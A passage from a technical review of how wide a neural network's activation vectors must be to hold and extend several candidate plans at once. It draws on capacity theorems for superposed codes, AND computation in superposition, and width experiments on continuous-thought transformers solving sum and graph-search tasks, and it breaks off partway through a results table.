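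Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, proved guarantees for related codes without assuming the noise is normally distributed. They showed that, for label-value pairs, a width proportional to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the number of symbols is enough to check whether the vector contains a given pair. This holds even if the network rounds every number in the sum to +1 or −1.

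However, the timing of the rounding matters a lot. If a network adds five random vectors and then rounds, the result agrees with the first vector on 69% of its numbers, where chance would be 50%. If the network rounds after every addition, Clarkson and colleagues' formula gives only 53%. A network that wrote a line into a vector one move at a time, and squashed the numbers between moves, could lose the first move.

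Better readouts raise the capacity considerably. According to the survey by Kleyko and colleagues, it first reached 1.2 bits per dimension and later 1.4. The later figure comes from Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, who compared ten readouts on vectors of 500 numbers. The best results depended on the size of the alphabet:

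| Symbols in the alphabet | Previous best (bits per dimension) | New best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

Several of these methods work mainly by subtracting what the readout has already identified. A first pass guesses every symbol. To check one guess, the method rebuilds the vectors of all the others and subtracts them, which removes most of the interference. Each wrong guess leaves two stray vectors, the true one that the method failed to remove and the false one that it subtracted. So subtraction reduces the noise if fewer than about half the guesses are wrong, and increases it if more are. A more careful version subtracts the most confident guess first and then reads the rest again. The best results came from combining this with the Lasso.

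The best readouts needed several orders of magnitude more operations than the simplest one. Simpler methods did as well or better when there was strong outside noise, or when Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues clipped the numbers in the vector to a narrow range. In a chess network, other features would add noise, and each round of subtraction would probably take at least one layer.

### Thirty options, five steps

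For the bound code with 1,200 features, the threshold rule allows 768/(8 × 7.09) ≈ 13.5 active features. Each line uses five features, so two complete lines fit, with room for three more moves. The whole-line code could hold five lines under the same rule.

The gap comes from the labels. A line takes 8 ln(30⁵) = 5 × 8 ln 30 ≈ 136 dimensions in the whole-line code and 5 × 8 ln 1,200 ≈ 284 in the bound code. The only difference is that each move in the bound code has to be distinguishable among 1,200 possible features instead of 30, which roughly doubles the dimensions it needs. The labels increase the dimensions by a larger factor when there are fewer options per step. With only three options, the bound code has 120 features and needs over four times as many dimensions per line as the whole-line code.

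Reading one slot at a time is more efficient. If the network knows that line 2 has exactly one third move, it only has to pick the best of 30 candidates. Under the threshold rule, noise of 1/2 in a single reading causes an error. Here the noise has to close a gap of 1 between two readings. Both are noisy, which makes the noise in their difference larger by a factor of √2, but the error probability still falls to roughly e^(−d/(4k)), compared with e^(−d/(8k)) for the threshold. Frady and colleagues' formula gives these results for 30 options:

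| Lines stored | Moves in the vector | Chance that a move is read correctly | Chance that a whole line is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 50 | 95% | 79% |
| 15 | 75 | 85% | 45% |

So the bound code can hold about five lines reliably with this readout. But the readout has to be given the line labels that are in use. If it looks up a line that isn't there, it still returns whichever of the 30 moves happens to score highest because of noise.

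Estimates in bits give larger numbers. At 0.5 bits per dimension, the vector has a capacity of 384 bits, enough for 15 lines of 24.5 bits each. This is an upper limit on the information the vector can hold. With the simple readout, a network would get fewer than half of the 15 lines completely right, as the table shows. It would recover more complete lines from a vector storing 10 (about eight) than from one storing 15 (about seven). For 30 options, the capacity is also lower, at nearly 0.4 bits per dimension, which reduces the limit to about 12 lines.

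With the best readouts that Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues tested, the capacity for 30 options should be around 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 40 lines. The ceiling can move so much because these readouts remove noise between passes. With 10 lines, for example, a simple first pass gets about 48 of the 50 moves right. Subtracting those guesses reduces the typical noise from about 0.25 to about 0.08, so a second pass should get nearly every move right.

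In this example, the answer therefore ranges from two lines to about 40 for the same vector and plans. Two is probably pessimistic, since the threshold rule checks all 1,200 features with one fixed cut-off. Reaching 40 would require a clean vector and far more computation than a few layers could do. About five seems the most realistic figure for a network that reads each slot once, if the vector contains little besides plans. All these figures are inferences from theorems and simulations with random vectors.

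### Ways to store less

The example treats every line as an independent list of five moves. Real plans overlap, and a network doesn't have to store everything about them.

When several lines begin with the same moves, the network can store those moves once, under a label of their own. If five lines share their first three moves and differ only in the last two, this takes 3 + 5 × 2 = 13 active features instead of 25. That just fits under the threshold rule, so the network can hold five lines instead of two. But the saving is greatest when the player has already settled on the first move. A player who is still choosing between a knight sacrifice and a queen check has to compare lines that share no opening moves.

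The network saves far more space if it stores only first moves and their values. Thirty possible first moves need only 30 perpendicular directions, and the strength of each feature can represent how good the move looks. All 30 fit in a vector of width 768 without interfering with each other. This is all a player needs to choose its next move, although the network isn't storing any candidate lines. It could have worked out the values one line at a time, keeping each result and overwriting the moves.

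This makes it hard to tell how many plans a network holds. If its activations show five promising first moves, the network may hold a complete line of play for each move or only a score.

A third saving is that the network can work out some moves again when it needs them instead of storing them. It can do this because the position stays in its activations throughout the calculation, much as the links stay in the prompt in the construction by Zhu and colleagues. In the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues studied, Black has to take the knight after it moves to g6, so the network has little need to store that reply. If the opponent's two moves in a five-step line are always forced, the network has to store only three moves per line, and the threshold rule then allows four lines instead of two.

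The figure of 24.5 bits per line assumes that all 30 options are equally likely at every step. A good chess network will assign very low probability to most legal moves. If only three moves are plausible at each step, a line carries 5 × log₂ 3 ≈ 7.9 bits, and the bound code can hold four lines under the threshold rule. But the stored labels would then mean something like "the second most plausible move here". To convert such a label back into a move, the network has to work out the position at that step and rank the moves again.

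A network can also avoid some of these problems by storing different moves in the vectors of different board squares. Gayler points out that two copies of the same vector stay distinct only if they are in separate parts of a network, and a chess network has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares.

A network that recomputes a line of moves instead of storing it uses less width but more layers. Each move depends on the position left by the previous move, so recomputing five moves may take five calculations in a row, and Leela has only 15 layers for everything it does.

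## Extending and comparing several plans in one pass

Besides storing its candidate lines, a planner must add the next move to each line, judge the resulting position and drop the lines that look worst. A search program does this one line at a time, but a neural network applies its weights once, to a vector that contains all the lines together.

Much of a layer consists of weighted sums, which cause no trouble here because they treat the parts of a mixture separately. If W is a table of weights, then W(x + y) = Wx + Wy. But weighted sums alone can't apply a conditional rule, such as "the rook gives mate if the h-file is open and the king has no escape square". That requires a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, and ReLU(x + y) usually differs from ReLU(x) + ReLU(y).

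Suppose a neuron signals mate when the features "the h-file is open" and "the king has no escape square" are both active. In one line the file is open but the king can escape, and in another the king is trapped but the file is closed. A vector holding both lines contains both features, so the neuron switches on for a mate that occurs in neither line. Labeling each feature with its line would solve this binding problem, but the network would then need a copy of every rule for each label. Whether it has room for the copies depends on how many rules it can fit into its neurons.

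### Many ANDs with few neurons

*Compressed Computation* (2025) separates two limitations that can arise here. The features may share dimensions, and the network may have fewer neurons than functions to compute. The usual test problem is to compute the AND of every pair of on-or-off features. One neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 features, this method needs about 50 million neurons, one for each pair.

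Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a much cheaper construction:

1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of the features, with weight 1, and give it an offset of −1. Its output is then zero unless at least two of its features are active.
2. To read the AND of two particular features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.
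3. If both features are active, each of these neurons has an output of at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron has a positive output only when it also happens to be connected to some other active feature.

Suppose 768 neurons are each connected to each feature with probability 1/10, so that about eight neurons are connected to both features in any given pair. If five features are active and only one of them belongs to the pair, the other four add about 0.4 to the reading, which should be 0. With ten active features, the false reading rises to about 0.9 on average, while a genuine pair gives about 1.8. Raising the cut-off to halfway between these values would still let thousands of false pairs through, because an average over eight neurons varies by about 0.3, and with 10,000 features there are about 100,000 pairs with exactly one active member.

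The theorem is about much larger networks. If the number of active features stays fixed, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log m. This assumes that each input feature is given as a separate number. If the inputs are in superposition, the construction needs about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear probe can read all the pairwise ANDs of features from a wide enough layer, even if its weights are random. So if a probe finds a combination of features, such as "knight on g6 and h-file open", that is weak evidence that the network uses it.

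Li and colleagues later worked out exactly how wide the stored vector must be. They assume random directions, a random set of k active features and a separate output unit for every AND. Depending on the cut-off and on how strictly they count errors, the width is between 2 and 16 times k ln m when k is very small compared with m. At width 768 with 10,000 features, their formulas for getting every output right give these limits on k:

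| What the network reads | Cut-off halfway between "on" and "off" | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Every single feature | about 10 | about 17 |
| The AND of every pair | about 5 | about 7 |

The limit falls because each AND depends on the sum of two noisy readings, while the margin for error stays the same. The errors also cluster, because each feature belongs to 9,999 pairs and one bad reading can spoil many ANDs at once.

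### The limit set by the weights

That calculation uses 50 million output units, far more than a layer has. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons a network needs if its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Their lower bound comes from counting bits. Specifying one pair out of 50 million takes about 25.6 bits, so specifying a list of m′ ANDs takes 25.6 × m′ bits. If a network can compute any such list given the right weights, those weights must be able to store that much information.

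In general, computing m′ features requires on the order of m′ log m′ bits in the weights. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). This means n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can represent exponentially many. With 2 useful bits per weight, a 768 × 768 table of weights could encode about 46,000 chosen ANDs.

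The bound holds for any activation function and, up to constants, for networks that make some errors. It applies even to a layer that only renames features, such as one that replaces each state with a fixed next state. The construction by Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons, but it doesn't contradict the bound because it computes one fixed function, the AND of every pair, so its weights don't have to encode a choice. The choice is encoded later, in the readouts that pick out particular ANDs, and the neuron count doesn't include those readouts.

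Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that nearly reaches the bound. It computes m′ chosen ANDs without error, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. In the most common case, where each input feeds only a few outputs, it sends the inputs to small overlapping groups of neurons, one group for each output.

For planning, the important question is how network size must grow with the number of active features, and the theory is much less settled on this. The near-optimal construction assumes that number is fixed. Extending it to v active features multiplies the network's size by a factor of order v × 2^v × log m, and v × 2^v is 160 for five active features but 10,240 for ten. Hänni and colleagues have a many-layer construction whose width grows only with the square of the number of active features. Nobody has shown that either rate of growth is necessary. The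 lower bounds already hold with two active features, so they limit how many rules a network can store but don't determine how many plans it can apply them to at once.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Extending a line by several moves takes several rounds of computation, and each round starts with the errors of the one before. If every layer tripled an error, an error of 0.02 would grow to 0.54 after three layers, enough for an "off" value to be read as "on". Hänni and colleagues note that simply stacking their AND layers can make errors grow exponentially.

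A nonlinear step can remove small errors. For example, the function

2 × ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 × ReLU(x − 3/4)

is exactly 0 for every x below 1/4 and exactly 1 for every x above 3/4. A reading of 0.11 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1, so the next layer starts with clean values. But this uses two neurons for each feature, which is impossible when features far outnumber neurons.

Hänni and colleagues therefore designed a correction layer that shares its neurons among the features. It reduces the interference by a large factor if the interference is already small and m is at most about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network of width d that alternates AND layers with correction layers can compute with about d^1.5 features at each stage, for as many stages as its depth allows. Adler and Shavit reach nearly d² features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes this to the cut-off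 they use after every stage.

There is weak evidence of such correction in real networks. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output.

Correction limits a planner in two ways. If every round of computation needs a second layer for correction, Leela's 15 layers allow seven rounds. A step that restores every feature to 0 or 1 also loses the scores. With a hard cut-off at 1/2, two lines with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 both become 1, which erases the information about which was better. The network could record scores with separate on-or-off features, such as "winning" and "slightly better", but this would add to the number of active features. The theorems cover only on-or-off features, so they don't establish how well a network could protect a graded score from noise.

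### A whole frontier in one thought

The search construction by Zhu and colleagues extends many paths at once and cleans up after every step. Its prompt lists the links of a graph, each as a start node, an end node and a marker, followed by the two candidate nodes and the root, where the search begins. Each activation vector has a main part, two spare parts called buffers, and a part for the position in the prompt. The two-layer network then works as follows:

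1. In the first layer, attention copies the start node of each link into the first buffer of that link's marker, and the end node into the second buffer. Every link is now in a single vector.
2. In the second layer, the network compares the current thought with the start node of every link. The dot product is positive if the thought contains that node and zero if it doesn't, so attention goes almost entirely to links that begin at a node already reached.
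3. Attention adds the end nodes of those links to the thought.
4. A filter computes the weight of every node in the result. It sets weights below 1/(4n) to 0 and all others to 1, where n is the number of nodes, and then rescales the vector to length 1. This is the next thought.

Take a graph with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G. The root is A and the candidates are E and G. The first thought gives A, B and C equal weights of 0.58. The second step then goes like this:

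| Node | Weight in the first thought | After adding the end nodes | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| B, C | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| D, E | 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| F, G | 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

To answer, the network adds both candidates to the final thought. E now counts twice, once as a candidate and once as a reached node, while every other node counts once, so the network chooses E.

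D thoughts are always enough, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get from one node to another. The best earlier result for a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes out its steps in words required on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. A two-layer network that Zhu and colleagues trained on such problems also attended mainly to links from nodes already reached.

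This speed requires wide vectors. If the node vectors are perpendicular, the main part of each vector needs at least one number per token in the vocabulary, and so does each buffer. A graph with 10,000 nodes would take more than 30,000 numbers per vector. The filter also has a separate unit for every token. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the parts could share dimensions in practice, but their theorem doesn't cover this.

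A rough calculation shows how the filter could fail as attention follows more links, if the nodes had random directions at width 768. The thought has a length of about 1 before the filter, so the typical interference in a reading would be about 0.036. Attention divides a fixed total among the links it follows, so each new node gets a weight of 1/(√3 × the number of links). With four links, this weight is 0.14, as in the table. With 16 links, it is 0.036, the same as the interference, and the filter could no longer tell new nodes from noise.

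The construction also does only part of what a planner does. Its filter gives every reached node the same weight, so it neither scores nodes nor discards poor ones. It determines only whether any path leads to a node, which isn't enough in a game with an opponent. If the frontier contains a position where White has given mate, Black may simply have blundered into it. To find a forced win, the network would have to check that White has an answer to every reply, which requires keeping the replies to different moves separate.

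### When a network can update a mixture as a whole

Gozeten and colleagues state a condition under which a network can process a mixture as if it were running each path separately. Let the current thought be a mixture of states e₁, e₂ and so on, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1. The condition is

update(α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …) = α₁ × update(e₁) + α₂ × update(e₂) + …

Updating the mixture must give the same result as updating each state alone and then mixing the results. Each update may depend on the problem and the latest thought, but not on earlier thoughts. Gozeten and colleagues assume this condition when they compare continuous and written reasoning, but they don't prove that language models satisfy it.

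If it holds, a network that takes m steps with v possible states at each step follows up to v^m paths at once, and each path is weighted by the product of its step probabilities. The vector needs only v weights, because paths that arrive at the same state share a weight from then on.

The condition holds for partial sums. In Gozeten and colleagues' task, the network puts a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For the list 2, 1, 4, the first step gives the states 2 and −2, with weight 1/2 each. The next step adds or subtracts 1. Updated separately, 2 leads to 3 and 1, and −2 leads to −1 and −3. Updating the mixture gives the same four states, with weight 1/4 each. The network's next step does not depend on how it reached a sum.

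Gozeten and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve this task, but their construction also needs a large width. It stores the 2^k states after k numbers in separate slots, each with at least one sine and one cosine, so ten numbers require 1,024 slots. If the ten numbers lie between 1 and 9, storing equal sums together would require at most 181 slots, because the totals range from −90 to 90.

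The condition fails when the correct next step depends on the path taken to the current state. In chess, two lines can lead to the same arrangement of pieces, but White can castle in only one of them because in the other the king has moved and come back. If both lines lead to the same state vector, no update of that vector is correct for both. Adding a feature for the right to castle fixes this by making the relevant history part of the state. That feature takes little capacity, but a search that must never visit the same node twice has to include the set of nodes visited so far, and a graph with N nodes has 2^N such sets.

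It also fails whenever the network has to compare two lines. Suppose x is better than y and the update should keep only the best line. The update keeps x if x is the only line, and y if y is the only line. For an equal mixture of the two, the condition therefore requires half x and half y, but the right result is x alone. An update that satisfies the condition can't drop a line for being worse than another, though it can drop one that is bad in itself, such as one that loses the queen, by sending its weight to a "discard" state.

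Even the sums task ends with a comparison, because the network has to pick the smallest total that isn't negative. If the network waits until the last step to compare, all the earlier updates stay simple, but the vector must hold every path until then. Comparing earlier keeps the number of paths small, but it requires a nonlinear step that depends on several paths at once and needs accurate readings of their scores.

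### Merging reachable sets

A transformer can also search from every node at once. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs without loops. The network received the links, a start node and a goal node, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers then used 2,000 test problems to work out how trained networks found the answer, by changing individual attention weights and input features.

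They found that each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from it, or in some cases a set of nodes that can reach it. Each layer merges these sets. If node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, attention copies node 3's set into node 1's, which then includes node 5. Merging two sets of equal size can double the set, so the distance covered can double with each layer, from 1 step to 16 in four layers. The construction by Zhu and colleagues would need 16 thoughts to cover the same distance.

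This method also partly avoids the binding problem. The network can choose a first step by checking which neighbour of the start has the goal in its set. It doesn't need to label the goal with a first step, because each neighbour has its own vector.

The method accounted for nearly all the problems in trained networks but not in an untrained one. Many of the merges, however, didn't combine the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues explain that the networks had more layers than they needed, so training didn't require them to double the sets every time. A network trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. Training also failed more often on larger graphs, and using bigger networks didn't solve this.

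Saparov and colleagues described what networks had learned. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what such networks can do in principle. The proofs concern depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck, then steps back and tries another branch. The network writes down each node it visits, so the record of the search is spread over many vectors.

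Their two-layer network chooses each step with two attention heads. One adds the nodes that the current node links to and subtracts those already visited, so the visited ones cancel. The other adds the node to go back to, at a lower strength, so the network steps back only if there is nothing new to visit. This takes a width proportional to the number of nodes N, with about log N bits per number. A one-layer network needs more resources on graphs with many links, where the number of heads times the width times the bits per number must grow at least as fast as N².

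Further layers let the network look ahead before each step. The first two layers set up the sets of neighbours, each middle layer doubles the distance those sets cover, and the last layer chooses a move. With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. It checks many continuations internally before each step, although it writes out only one path.

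The look-ahead only tests whether the goal is within range, so it doesn't always find the shortest path. Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient-based training can find the two-layer search when the first layer is fixed in advance and the training data is specially designed. For the deeper networks, they prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### What doubling demands of each vector

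Doubling saves layers, but the sets of nodes have to fit into the vectors. Ma and Sojoudi use a width proportional to N, and in Saparov and colleagues' experiments each node had its own input coordinate. With that much room, a vector can hold any set of nodes without interference.

Suppose instead that there are 10,000 possible nodes with random directions, and the network uses the simple cut-off at 1/2. The width then has to be about 8 × ln 10,000 ≈ 74 times the number of nodes in the set:

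| Merges | Nodes in one vector | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 150 |
| 2 | 4 | about 290 |
| 3 | 8 | about 590 |
| 4 | 16 | about 1,180 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2,360 |
| 6 | 64 | about 4,720 |

At width 768, the network could merge three times before false nodes began to appear, and doubling the width would allow only one more merge. After eight merges, the set could have 256 nodes and would need a width of almost 19,000, which is more than the 10,000 dimensions needed to give each of the 10,000 nodes its own. These figures are inferences from the storage theorems, not measurements of a trained network.

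Branching makes the problem worse. The table assumes that each merge doubles the number of nodes. If each merge doubles the distance instead, and every node links to three new nodes, then each merge squares the number of nodes at the edge of the search, from 3 at distance 1 to 9 at distance 2, 81 at distance 4 and 6,561 at distance 8.

Merging needs a vector for every node before the search starts. The prompt supplies these vectors in these graph problems, but a chess network has no vector for a position five moves ahead until it computes that position. It also has far fewer vectors than there are positions to consider.

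A network could stay within its width by keeping only the best eight nodes after each merge, much like beam search. But it would then have to compare the nodes each time, using scores accurate enough to rank them. If comparing and cleaning up took one extra layer per merge, half of the search layers would be used for pruning.

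## Experiments that vary vector width and the number of paths

All the limits so far come from theorems, hand-built constructions and simulations with random vectors. Training could produce better arrangements than these, or it could leave some of a vector's capacity unused. In the most direct test, presented at ICLR in 2026, Gozeten and colleagues trained small transformers of several widths to follow a set number of paths at once.

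### Sixteen paths through four digits

The test uses the sums task from the previous section, in which a network chooses a sign for each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. Each list has four digits from 1 to 9, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose the signs, and each way is a path. For the list 9, 7, 4, 1, the best choice is −9 + 7 + 4 − 1 = 1. The running totals along this path are −9, −2, 2 and 1. The network produces three continuous thoughts, one for each of the first three running totals, and then outputs the final total.

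The training targets determine how many paths the thoughts should contain. Gozeten and colleagues rank the 16 paths by how close to zero they end and keep the best B, where B is the path budget. The target for each thought is the average of the vectors for the running totals on those B paths. With a budget of 1, they keep only the correct path. The target for the last step is always the right answer alone. For the list 9, 7, 4, 1, the thoughts should contain these running totals:

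| Path budget B | First thought | Second thought | Third thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | ±9 | ±2 | ±2 |
| 8 | ±9 | ±2 | ±2, ±6 |
| 16 | ±9 | ±2, ±16 | ±2, ±6, ±12, ±20 |

Even with a budget of 16, a thought never contains more than eight states, because the last sign is still undecided when the network produces its third thought. The order of the digits also matters, since budgets of 8 and 16 give the same targets when the same digits come in the order 1, 4, 7, 9.

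### Accuracy at three widths

The networks have two layers with two attention heads each, and only the final answer counts. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five training runs:

| Path budget B | Width 16 | Width 24 | Width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

In the two wider networks, accuracy rises with the budget and levels off near 100%. In the narrowest, it peaks at a budget of 8 and then drops by 12 points. Gozeten and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a large budget fills the vector with running totals, while a small one forces the network to decide early.

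For the list 9, 7, 4, 1, a network with a budget of 16 can leave every comparison to the last step. With a budget of 8, the second thought leaves out ±16, so by then the network must have worked out that 9 and 7 need opposite signs. With a budget of 1, it has to choose the sign of the 9 at the first step. But reversing all the signs of the best path gives −1 instead of 1, so the right sign for the 9 depends on how the whole sum ends, and the network has to solve more or less the entire puzzle before its first thought.

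At width 16, budgets of 1 and 16 do equally badly, probably for opposite reasons. A budget of 8 is a compromise because it removes some of the totals and only requires the network to rule out the worse half of the paths. At width 24, all the totals fit, and ruling out paths early no longer helps.

The row for a budget of 1 is a control, because those networks follow a single path. Going from width 16 to width 32 still raises their accuracy by 29 points, so width also helps for reasons unrelated to rival paths. The evidence for a limit on parallel paths is that extra width helps much more when the network has more paths to follow, as the hypothesis predicts. Going from width 16 to width 24 removes a third of the errors with a budget of 1 (from 44.5% to 29.6%), but more than nine tenths of the errors with a budget of 16 (from 44.7% to 3.4%).

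But this comparison doesn't separate storing paths from working on them. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) likens the width of a transformer to the number of processors in a parallel computer. A wider network can do more calculations in each step, and updating eight totals takes more of them than updating one. The narrow network might be able to store eight totals but not to add the next digit to all of them, or to pick out the right one at the end.

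### How hard is it to hold eight totals?

This is superposition in the sense of shared dimensions. Four digits can give any total from −36 to 36, so there are 73 possible states, and they can't all have perpendicular directions in a space of 16 to 32 dimensions. The trained networks also do far better than the estimates for random directions. At width 32 with 73 states, the threshold rule k < d/(8 ln n) doesn't allow even one active feature, but the network handles eight with 99% accuracy.

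Part of the reason is that the sets of totals are predictable. The eight totals in the third thought depend only on the first three digits, regardless of their order, and there are 165 combinations of three digits from 1 to 9. So the vector has to distinguish at most 165 sets, while there are about 13 billion ways to choose eight totals out of 73. A network holding eight unrelated chess positions wouldn't have this advantage. The packing bound doesn't explain the failure at width 16, since it would allow eight arbitrary totals at a width of about 11.

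The digits also stay in the prompt, so the network can recompute part of the answer at the last step. Gozeten and colleagues trained a network of width 32 to answer without any thoughts, and it was right 68.4% of the time. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about what the thoughts contained.

The task is also very small. There are 6,561 possible lists, or 495 if lists with the same digits in a different order count as one. (The researchers kept all the orderings of a list together, either in the training data or in the test data, so the networks couldn't score well by memorising answers.)

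For planning, the biggest gap is that the network never has to produce a plan. It outputs only the final total, without the signs that lead to it. When the third thought for 9, 7, 4, 1 contains 2 and 6, it doesn't record that the 2 came from −9 + 7 + 4 and the 6 from 9 − 7 + 4. The thoughts hold only the current partial sums and omit even the sign of the 9, which would be a game player's next move.

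### Counting paths with entropy

High accuracy doesn't prove that a network followed the paths in its training targets. Gozeten and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the possible totals. If total i has the probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −(the sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ over all totals)

The entropy H is measured in nats. For N equally likely totals it is ln N, so e^H converts any entropy back into a number of equally weighted states. If the first two digits are both 5, for instance, the four paths lead to 10, 0, 0 and −10, so 0 has a probability of 1/2, while 10 and −10 have 1/4 each. The entropy is then 1.04 nats, which makes the four paths equivalent to e^1.04, or about 2.8, equally weighted states.

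The measurements come from an even smaller network, with one layer and one attention head at width 32. Its targets included all 16 paths:

| Thought | Paths so far | States expected after paths meet | Measured entropy (nats) | Measured states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.0 | 0.690 | 2.0 |
| Second | 4 | 3.8 | 1.368 | 3.9 |
| Third | 8 | 7.0 | 1.959 | 7.1 |

Gozeten and colleagues compare the measurements with 2, 4 and 8 states, and the third thought falls slightly short of 8. But their comparison doesn't account for paths that meet at the same state. If all digits are equally likely, these overlaps lower the average entropy to 1.348 nats in the second thought and 1.941 in the third, which gives the expected numbers in the table. The network's measurements match these numbers almost exactly, so there is no sign that it lost any paths. At the final answer, the entropy drops to 0.246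 nats, or 1.3 states.

Entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, so a network that gave equal probabilities to seven wrong totals would get the same score. That seems unlikely here because all three thoughts match so closely. The probabilities are read from a vector of 32 numbers, so the result shows that a vector this narrow can specify about seven of 73 states, at least when the states form one of a few familiar sets.

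Gozeten and colleagues report these entropies only for width 32. Repeating the measurement at width 16, where the full budget failed, would have been more informative. If the third thought contained only four or five states, the narrow vector would have lost some of the paths, but if it still contained seven, the problem would lie in the final comparison.

### Networks that choose their own mixture

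In the sums task, the researchers decided how many paths each network should follow, but the hypothesis is about what networks do without that instruction. The graph search experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They trained a two-layer transformer of width 768 on the same two-candidate search problem that their construction solves. The problems came from a puzzle set called ProsQA and took three or four steps to solve. The training targets showed only the correct path, one node at a time, so the network was never explicitly trained to consider other branches.

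It did so anyway. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, compared with about 75% for the same network reasoning in written steps and 83% for a 12-layer network reasoning in written steps. The average attention that each thought gave to different links shows how it divided its effort:

| Links | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nodes not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
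| From nodes at the edge of the search | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At the first step, a link on the correct path gets only slightly more attention than the average link at the edge of the search. By the fourth step, it gets nearly four times as much. So the network starts with something like a broad strategy and increasingly favours the best branch, but it never drops the others entirely.

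Zhu and colleagues suspected that the preference came from training on the correct path, so they trained another network whose target at each step was a random node at the edge of the search. Its accuracy was also nearly perfect, and it explored in much the same way. But they didn't vary the width, so their results don't show whether a narrower network would have considered fewer branches.

### The critical width for graph search

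Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took up the same setup and varied the width. Their networks also started from random weights and learned to use continuous thoughts on a simplified ProsQA, with graphs of about 28 nodes and a vocabulary of 40 tokens. After training, they tested each network both with its thoughts and without them. Guessing between the two candidates would be right half the time. The table gives the percentages of correct answers:

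| Width | 2 layers, with thoughts | 2 layers, without | 4 layers, with thoughts | 4 layers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.4 |
| 32 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| 64 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 60.4 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 27.2 | 66.6 | 60.6 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 57.8 | 90.5 | 32.7 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 32.0 | 96.2 | 16.0 |

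Accuracy improves slowly up to width 256 and then jumps to over 90% at width 384. The narrow networks barely use their thoughts, since removing them costs at most a few points. The wide ones depend on them heavily. (Some of the wide networks score far below 50% without their thoughts. Removing the thoughts evidently confuses these networks as well as depriving them of information, so the size of the drop exaggerates how much the thoughts contribute.)

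Interference between nodes can't fully explain the sharp improvement at a certain width, though we would expect one if the frontier had to fit into the vector. A vector of width 64 has room for a perpendicular direction for each of the 40 tokens, yet the networks at that width do little better than guessing. For 40 tokens, the construction by Zhu and colleagues needs 120 numbers plus a few more for positions. That fits easily into a vector of width 256, but the two-layer network at that width gets only 75% right. Either training doesn't find the compact solution, or the network needs the extra width for something else.

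The critical width also depends on details unrelated to the number of paths. Gozeten and colleagues trained four-layer networks of width 32 on their own version of ProsQA, with five-step questions. A network trained with Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts, got 90.0% right. Using averages over all the paths as training targets raised accuracy to 93.4%. The four-layer network of the same width in the table above scored 53.9%. The two groups present the graphs differently and use different training schedules, which apparently can matter more than a tenfold difference in width.

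### Width against depth

Wider networks also have more weights, which alone could explain the improvement. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore compared networks that each had about 15 million weights, so those with more layers were narrower. Accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers to 72.4% with twelve, and the researchers concluded that width matters far more than depth.

However, their appendix also gives results for networks that kept a width of 768 at every depth. Both sets are averages over three training runs:

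| Layers | Width at 15 million weights | With thoughts | Without | With thoughts at width 768 | Without at width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
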